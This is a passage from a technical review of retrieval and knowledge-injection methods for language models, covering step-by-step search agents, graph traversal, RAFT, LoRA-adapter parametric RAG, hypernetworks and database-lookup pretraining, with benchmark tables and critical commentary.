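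Long chains remained very difficult. The top five passages included everything needed for 67.7 percent of two-step questions, 41.6 percent of three-step questions and 6.1 percent of four-step questions. The drop is steeper than the multiplication formula alone would give, partly because three of the five passages can be irrelevant on a two-step question but only one can be on a four-step question.

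### Searching step by step

A language model can also act as an agent and plan the searches itself. After one search finds that Mira Solt designed the Orrin Bridge, the model can search for "Mira Solt birthplace". This uses more computation than a chain retriever because the language model has to run again for every search.

Java, Koundinyan and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalRAG*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search in this way and to stop when it had found enough. At each step, the model writes a short thought and either a search query or an instruction to finish. The system adds the retrieved passages to the prompt, and the model continues. When it stops, a separate language model writes the answer. The training used only 1,000 examples and had two stages:

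1. Fine-tune the model on long searches, so that it learns to explore. In 90 percent of these examples, it had to use every search available.
2. Use reinforcement learning to teach it when to stop. The reward is highest when the model stops as soon as further searches would add nothing useful.

If the model stops too late, its main reward depends on

`log((1 − Δ) / Δ)`

where Δ is the number of extra searches divided by the maximum allowed. With a maximum of six, one extra search gives a reward of about 1.6, before any cap, and three give zero.

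The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of open-ended questions, with Wikipedia as the source. Another language model judged the answers.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 28.1 | 28.4 | 10.6 |
| One search | 51.0 | 28.8 | 18.5 |
| Step-by-step search with prompting alone | 64.2 | 45.6 | 29.2 |
| FrugalRAG | 68.5 | 48.9 | 33.7 |

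On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a single search hardly helped, but step-by-step search raised accuracy by about 20 points. Prompting the model to search repeatedly, without training, produced most of this improvement. Training added 3 to 5 points and reduced the number of searches. FrugalRAG averaged about two searches per question on HotpotQA and three on the other datasets, with more searches for MuSiQue questions that required more steps.

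More searching did not always produce better answers. After the first stage of training, the model used about six searches per question. On MuSiQue, its retrieval recall was higher than after the second stage (59.1 percent versus 54.0 percent), but its accuracy was lower, at 30.1 percent. The extra passages may have distracted the model that wrote the answers.

*Beyond One-Shot Expansion* (2026) also found a large improvement in search but a small one in answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its method of searching in several rounds raised a retrieval score for the top ten results from 75.6 to 91.5. The share of exactly correct answers was 44.2 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for the best earlier method.

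Part of the difficulty is keeping track of what the system has found. Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a prompt called SLEUTH that asks it to update three lists after every search:

- **Confirmed facts**, each with its source, such as that Mira Solt designed the Orrin Bridge.
- **Possible answers**, with the evidence for and against each.
- **Open questions**, such as where Solt was born. The most important one determines the next search.

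The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on MuSiQue for SLEUTH and for ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching but keeps no such lists.

| Method | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 54.6 | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| SLEUTH | 66.5 | 63.7 | 53.1 |

Accuracy fell less than the multiplication formula would predict. If the 66.5 percent accuracy on two-step questions came from two equally difficult steps, each step would succeed about 82 percent of the time, and accuracy on four-step questions would be about 44 percent. SLEUTH scored 53.1 percent on the four-step questions, perhaps because the model, which had up to 20 turns per question, could try again after a failed search.

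The search was easy, however, because for each MuSiQue question the model searched only 20 supplied paragraphs, which included the ones it needed. FrugalRAG had to search all of Wikipedia and used a much smaller model, so the two systems' scores aren't comparable.

Unstructured notes did not help on four-step questions, where accuracy was 41.7 percent. A list of confirmed facts raised it to 49.9 percent, so most of the benefit came from keeping them separate from everything else.

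With the full set of lists, however, the model often kept checking an answer it had already found, and it ran out of turns on 24.7 percent of four-step questions. Liu added an instruction, shown to the model after 14 turns, to answer from the facts collected so far. This reduced the share of unfinished questions to 11.1 percent and raised accuracy from 49.1 to 53.1 percent. The same instruction did not help a model that kept no lists.

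### Following a chain of triplets

In a knowledge graph, a system can move from the Orrin Bridge to Mira Solt and then to Tartu without guessing which words to search for. But following every triplet for several steps soon produces too many to examine, so most systems keep only those that look most relevant at each step.

This can remove the bridge entity before its importance is clear. *Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which song by a certain singer won a certain award. All of the singer's songs look equally relevant at first, because the information about the award is one step further away. If the system keeps only a few songs, it may discard the right one. Early mistakes of this kind were the most common cause of the failures that Hong, Yang and colleagues examined in existing systems.

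Their system looks ahead before it discards anything:

1. Follow triplets for up to three steps from the entities in the question, removing only those that seem clearly irrelevant.
2. Pass information from the distant entities back toward the starting point. The song that leads to the award now gets a higher score than the others.
3. Give the triplets with the highest scores to a language model, which saves the useful ones and writes new questions about what is still missing.
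4. Repeat the search with these questions. A triplet that scored too low earlier can return if a new question makes it relevant.

On ComplexWebQuestions, the version with GPT-4 included a correct answer in 87.4 percent of its responses, compared with 75.0 percent for the best earlier system on the same measure. This measure is generous because a response can contain several answers, and the top answer was correct for 78.4 percent of the questions. In a version with GPT-4o, removing the step that passes information back lowered the share of responses with a correct answer from 87.0 to 78.6 percent.

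Looking ahead also reduced how often the system ran the language model, to an average of 2.8 times per question on ComplexWebQuestions, compared with 13.3 for an earlier system that explored the graph one step at a time. However, Hong and colleagues trained the part that scores triplets on examples with known paths to the answer. A developer with a new knowledge graph may not have such examples.

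## Can the two methods be combined?

Some combinations of training and retrieval give more correct answers than retrieval alone, but simply doing both doesn't reliably help. When Soudani and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts before giving them documents, small models improved but larger ones often did slightly worse. The methods in the table connect training and retrieval more closely.

| Combination | What the developer trains | What happens when a question arrives |
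|---|---|---|
| Learning to read | The model, on questions with documents in the prompt | The system adds retrieved text to the prompt |
| Retrieving weights | A LoRA adapter for each document | The system finds the relevant adapters and adds them to the model |
| Generating weights | A second network that turns facts into an adapter | The second network produces an adapter for the facts it receives |
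| Learning to look facts up | A new model, from scratch | The model queries a database while it writes |

### Training a model to read retrieved text

Fine-tuning on questions and answers alone gives a model no practice in using documents. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, instead fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with documents in the prompt. They prepared the training examples as follows:

1. Put the document that answers the question in the prompt, along with four "distractor" documents that don't.
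2. In some examples, leave out the right document and include only distractors.
3. Have GPT-4 write a response that quotes the relevant sentences, reasons from them and ends with the known answer.

For the question "Who designed the Orrin Bridge?", the prompt might contain the page about that bridge and four pages about other bridges. The model would learn to first quote the sentence that names Mira Solt as the designer, and then answer.

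The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the five test sets. PubMedQA has yes-or-no questions about medical research, and the Hugging Face and TensorFlow sets require code that calls a particular machine-learning model.

| Method | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no documents | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with documents | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 60.3 |
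| RAFT, with documents | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5, with documents | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 | 65.6 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, adding documents lowered accuracy on every set except PubMedQA. In one case, the model was asked for a film's screenwriter and gave the film's title, although the screenwriter's name was in the text. With documents, RAFT did much better than ordinary fine-tuning on HotpotQA and Hugging Face, which suggests that it mainly changed how the model used evidence. Part of the improvement came from the written reasoning. Without it, RAFT scored 25.6 percent on HotpotQA, still far above ordinary fine-tuning.

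RAFT may also train some facts into the model. When a training example lacks the right document, the model can lower its loss only by memorizing the answer or guessing it. The best share of training examples with the right document was 40, 60 or 100 percent, depending on the question set. On TensorFlow, RAFT with documents barely beat ordinary fine-tuning without them, so retrieval added little there. Testing the RAFT model without documents would show how much it had memorized, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

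Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their method's effect on false answers is unknown. It may increase them, because the examples without the right document train the model to answer when the evidence is missing. Joren and colleagues found that fine-tuning Mistral on documents increased its false answers even when some of the training answers were "I don't know".

### Retrieving weights instead of text

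Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, stored each document as a LoRA adapter. They argue that models use knowledge in their weights more effectively than text in a prompt. Their method has four steps, the first of which takes place before any questions arrive:

1. Have the model rewrite each document once and generate three question-answer pairs about it. Train a rank-2 adapter on this text, for one pass, in the MLP blocks.
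2. When a question arrives, use BM25 to find the three most relevant documents.
3. Add their adapters to the original weights.
4. Let the changed model answer the question without any documents in its prompt.

For each matrix, the third step computes

`W = W₀ + α (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃)`

where α sets the strength of the change. On four question sets, Llama 3 8B had an average token F1 of 27.0 with retrieved text, 36.1 with adapters and 41.5 with both. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, text was slightly ahead of adapters, at 26.9 compared with 26.1.

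However, token F1 favors short answers, and the adapters had taught the models to answer briefly. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about someone who fractured her nose. The model with an adapter answered "her nose" and scored 1.0. The model given text gave the same answer in a longer sentence and scored 0.33.

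Practice with the format also had a large effect in Su and colleagues' own results. Before training the document adapters for Llama 3 8B, they trained a starting adapter on 600 questions that came from the same benchmarks but were not in the test. This raised the average F1 from 36.1 to 43.1.

Tang, Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison with a judge model that checked whether a reply of any length contained the right answer. They also wrote 600 questions about news from 2025, which the models could not have seen in pretraining, and gave the models the right passages directly. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

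| Model and questions | No documents | Text | Adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, older sets | 22.0 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, older sets | 17.9 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, older sets | 27.9 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, news | 8.5 | 64.2 | 13.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, news | 7.2 | 64.0 | 9.2 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 15.8 | 69.8 | 20.3 | 77.2 |

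Adapters had no consistent advantage on the older question sets, which draw on Wikipedia, and they did very badly on the news questions. There, adapters added less than 5 points to the 7-billion-parameter model's score, while text added 54. The older sets are therefore a poor test of whether an adapter can store a new fact.

The model also saw each fact only a handful of times in training, which used one rewrite, three question-answer pairs and a single pass. Rakotonirina and colleagues trained much larger adapters on far more examples, and theirs achieved most of the improvement that came from having the document in the prompt. The news results are therefore evidence only against this way of making adapters.

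### Why using both can help

It is less obvious why adapters that store so little improve a model that already has the text. Tang, Ni and colleagues suggest that the adapters carry a document's general subject, which helps the model find and combine the details in its prompt. They found that the adapters had most of their effect in the late layers.

The gain from adding document adapters to the text could also come from practice at answering questions. To test this, the researchers trained one general adapter on 400 examples from many documents and used it with the text. On HotpotQA, with the right passages supplied, Qwen2.5 7B scored 67.3 percent with text alone, 73.0 percent with the general adapter and 80.7 percent with the document adapters, so practice accounted for less than half of the gain. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the general adapter helped Qwen2.5 1.5B more than the document adapters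 did. The model scored 28.3 percent with text alone, 47.3 percent with the general adapter and 40.0 percent with the document adapters.

Combining the two methods also made models more likely to follow passages that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. This helps when a passage corrects an outdated fact, but the passages in this test were false, so the same tendency would make a model repeat errors in its documents. The study did not report false answers separately from refusals.

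Each adapter for Llama 3 8B takes up about 4.7 MB, thousands of times more than a 100-word passage. Adapters for all 21 million Wikipedia chunks in Lewis and colleagues' store would need about 100 terabytes. Su and colleagues suggest making adapters only for the most popular documents, but retrieval is most useful for facts about unpopular subjects.

They also estimate that making adapters saves computation overall once the system receives more than twice as many questions as it has documents. In their tests on 2WikiMultiHopQA, answering with adapters took 2.34 seconds, plus 0.32 seconds to load them, compared with 3.03 seconds for ordinary RAG. Tang, Ni and colleagues expect adapters to be slower than RAG in a busy system, because current software switches between them slowly.

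Adding several adapters creates another problem. Each contains both facts and habits of answering, so adding three adapters adds the habits three times. Averaging the adapters avoids this, but accuracy collapsed when Rakotonirina and colleagues tried it. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes training a shared adapter for the task first, then freezing it while training an adapter for each document. The system would add the shared adapter once and combine only the document adapters.

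### Loading adapters only when the model is unsure

Yue, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, load adapters partway through an answer. The name comes from models that contain many specialized parts, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. Here the experts are document adapters stored outside the model, and BM25 does the routing:

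1. Before each token, calculate the model's uncertainty, `−Σ p(v) log p(v)`, where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.
2. If the result is above 2.0, search for documents that match the question and the answer so far. With natural logarithms, 2.0 is about as uncertain as an even choice among seven tokens.
3. Add the adapters for the top three documents, and continue writing.
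4. Keep these adapters until the uncertainty exceeds the threshold again.

The adapters change only the MLP block in the last layer. This block does not affect the stored keys and values, so the KV cache remains valid after every switch. Changing an earlier layer would alter the keys and values that later layers compute, so the system would have to process the whole text again each time. The drawback is that the model has no later layers in which to build on an added fact before it writes the next token.

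Yue and colleagues tested the method on two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, using 300 questions from each of four sets. It scored best or tied for best on 11 of 14 measures, though some leads were tiny. On HotpotQA, for example, Llama 3.2 1B gave exactly correct answers to 18.0 percent of the questions with this method and 17.0 percent with ordinary RAG, a difference of three questions. The lead was larger on Quasar-T, a set of trivia questions, at 31.3 percent to 28.0 percent.

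The method took 2.7 seconds per question, compared with 1.9 for ordinary RAG, and used nearly three times as much memory. It was much faster than FLARE, an older system that also searches when the model's confidence is low but puts the results in the prompt.

Uncertainty is a weak signal for this purpose because a model can be confidently wrong. Su and colleagues found that FLARE rarely searched when it used Qwen2.5 1.5B, because that model was confident whether or not it knew the answer. The tests of Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts measured exact matches, F1 and accuracy, so they don't show how many false answers it prevents.

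### Generating weights from facts

Training and storing an adapter for every document takes a lot of compute and storage. A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, could produce an adapter whenever a system needs one. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) describes a system called DyPRAG that works this way. The model reads a document, and the hypernetwork converts the model's internal vector at the last token into the adapter's matrices A and B. The developer still has to train many document adapters first, because the hypernetwork learns to reproduce them.

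In Tang, Ni and colleagues' news test, DyPRAG gave little or no improvement. Llama 3.2 1B scored 9.2 percent with DyPRAG's adapters and 8.5 percent without any documents, while Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 6.0 percent with the adapters and 7.2 percent without any documents. This may be because the hypernetwork produced nearly the same adapter for every passage. Adapters for passages from different articles were about as similar as those for passages from the same article.

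These adapters still raised Qwen's accuracy from 64.0 to 69.5 percent when the passage was also in the prompt. Since they contained so little about the passage, the gain is further evidence that some of the benefit of combining the two methods comes from practice at the task.

A single vector may be too small to summarize a document. The generator in *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) instead receives a vector for every token and uses attention to extract the relevant information.

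Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, studied how such networks improve with size and with the number of facts. They generated questions from Wikidata triplets, each requiring one to four facts, and used 1.25 million for training. Each training step works as follows:

1. Give the hypernetwork several facts written as sentences, usually four. One is relevant to the question and the others are random.
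2. Average its internal vectors for these sentences into one vector, h.
3. For each matrix in the later half of the target model, calculate `A = tanh(W_A h)` and `B = tanh(W_B h)`. W_A and W_B are trained weights, and tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1.
4. Add a small multiple of BA to the target model's matrix, and have the model answer the question.
5. Adjust the hypernetwork to make the correct answer more probable. The target model's own weights stay frozen.

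The results are losses, not accuracy scores. As the number of facts per example rose from 2 to 52, the loss on new questions from familiar subject areas followed

`loss = 0.667 × N^(−0.080)`

where N is the number of facts. This is a drop from about 0.63 to 0.49, which corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of each correct answer token from about 53 to 61 percent. The loss on reworded questions from unfamiliar subject areas fell by only about 9 percent.

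Dhankhar and colleagues think adding irrelevant facts helped because more context makes it easier for the hypernetwork to identify the relevant fact. But examples with 52 facts also gave it far more facts in total and took almost 14 times as much computation as examples with two, so the result doesn't show that one adapter can hold 52 facts reliably.

They also compared the hypernetwork with LoRA and full fine-tuning as the target model grew. On reworded questions from unfamiliar areas, doubling the target model's size reduced the loss by about 7 percent with the hypernetwork, 6 percent with LoRA and 5 percent with full fine-tuning. In familiar areas, the two fine-tuning methods improved slightly faster with size than the hypernetwork did.

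Conclusions about storage are hard to draw from this comparison because none of the test triplets appeared in the training data. Dhankhar and colleagues describe the adapters both as conditioned on facts at inference and as working without access to them, so it is unclear whether the hypernetwork received the relevant fact at test time. If it did, it had information that the fine-tuned models lacked; otherwise, the test measured something other than recall of the added facts. They did not test retrieval or count false answers. The largest hypernetworks were bigger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model they were changing.

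### Training a model from the start to look facts up

The other methods begin with a model that already has facts in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts out of the weights during pretraining:

1. GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents. After filtering out poor examples, the researchers use the rest to train a smaller model, which marks the facts in a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produces a database of 54.6 million triplets.
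2. The program inserts a database query and its result before each marked fact. For the Orrin Bridge, the text would contain a query for the bridge's designer and the result "Mira Solt", followed by the original words.
3. A new model trains on this text, but the loss leaves out the results returned by the database.
4. When the finished model writes a query, the system finds the closest match in the database and inserts the answer. The model then continues writing.

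The third step does not reward the model for predicting "Mira Solt" as the result of the query. The model learns to write a suitable query and to use whatever result is returned.

Unlike the other studies in this section, this one measured something close to false answers. The models wrote biographies, and FActScore measured the share of their claims that a trusted source supported. In a second test, the models completed short statements. The table gives both results as percentages.

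| Model | Supported claims | Completed statements |
|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| 382 million parameters, with lookups | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same model with the database off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

With lookups, the small model came close to Llama 2, which has 18 times as many parameters. Turning off the database removed the advantage, so the model depended on the database for many facts. Even with lookups, about two-thirds of its claims were unsupported. Lookups added supported claims more effectively than they removed unsupported ones. Without the score's penalty for short answers, the figures imply roughly 23 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 27 for the ordinary model.

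Zhao and colleagues also compared lookups with ordinary RAG, using models with 355 million parameters. Lookups did better on biographies, where 23.9 percent of claims were supported, compared with 20.1 percent for RAG. RAG did better on completing statements, scoring 75.8 percent to lookups' 58.7 percent, perhaps because whole articles contain more of the needed information than the triplets do. The RAG system may have used a different base model, since its scores without retrieval match those of OpenAI's original GPT-2.

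A database also makes facts easier to remove. In a test with 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues removed 5 percent of the data by deleting database entries, and the model kept its other abilities. A standard method that removes facts through further training reduced those abilities. The database approach can still produce errors if a triplet is wrong or the search returns a poor match, and it works only for facts that fit into triplets.

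### Why looking facts up needs fewer parameters

Lookups have a theoretical advantage because weights have limited room. A model with P parameters that each store b bits can perfectly recall N independent facts, each with K equally likely answers, only if

`N ≤ bP / log₂ K`

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store at most about 260 million birthplaces chosen from 200 cities.

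A model that looks facts up can learn a procedure instead of memorizing each fact. It copies the name from the question, chooses a relation such as "born in", sends the query and copies the result. The same procedure works for a database of a thousand birthplaces or a billion, so the model doesn't have to grow with the number of facts. It may need more parameters to handle more relations or more ways of asking.

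The limit on weights is looser if some facts follow from others or if the developer accepts some errors. The argument also assumes the database contains the right answer and the query finds it. A larger database can contain more entries that are easy to confuse, such as people with the same name, so search may become less accurate even though the model has enough parameters.

Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this argument but don't test the limit directly. At 2 bits per parameter, their ordinary 382-million-parameter model could store about 14 bits for each triplet in the database, enough for many facts if it used all its capacity for them. But it was trained for only eight passes over the text, so most facts probably appeared too few times for it to use that capacity.
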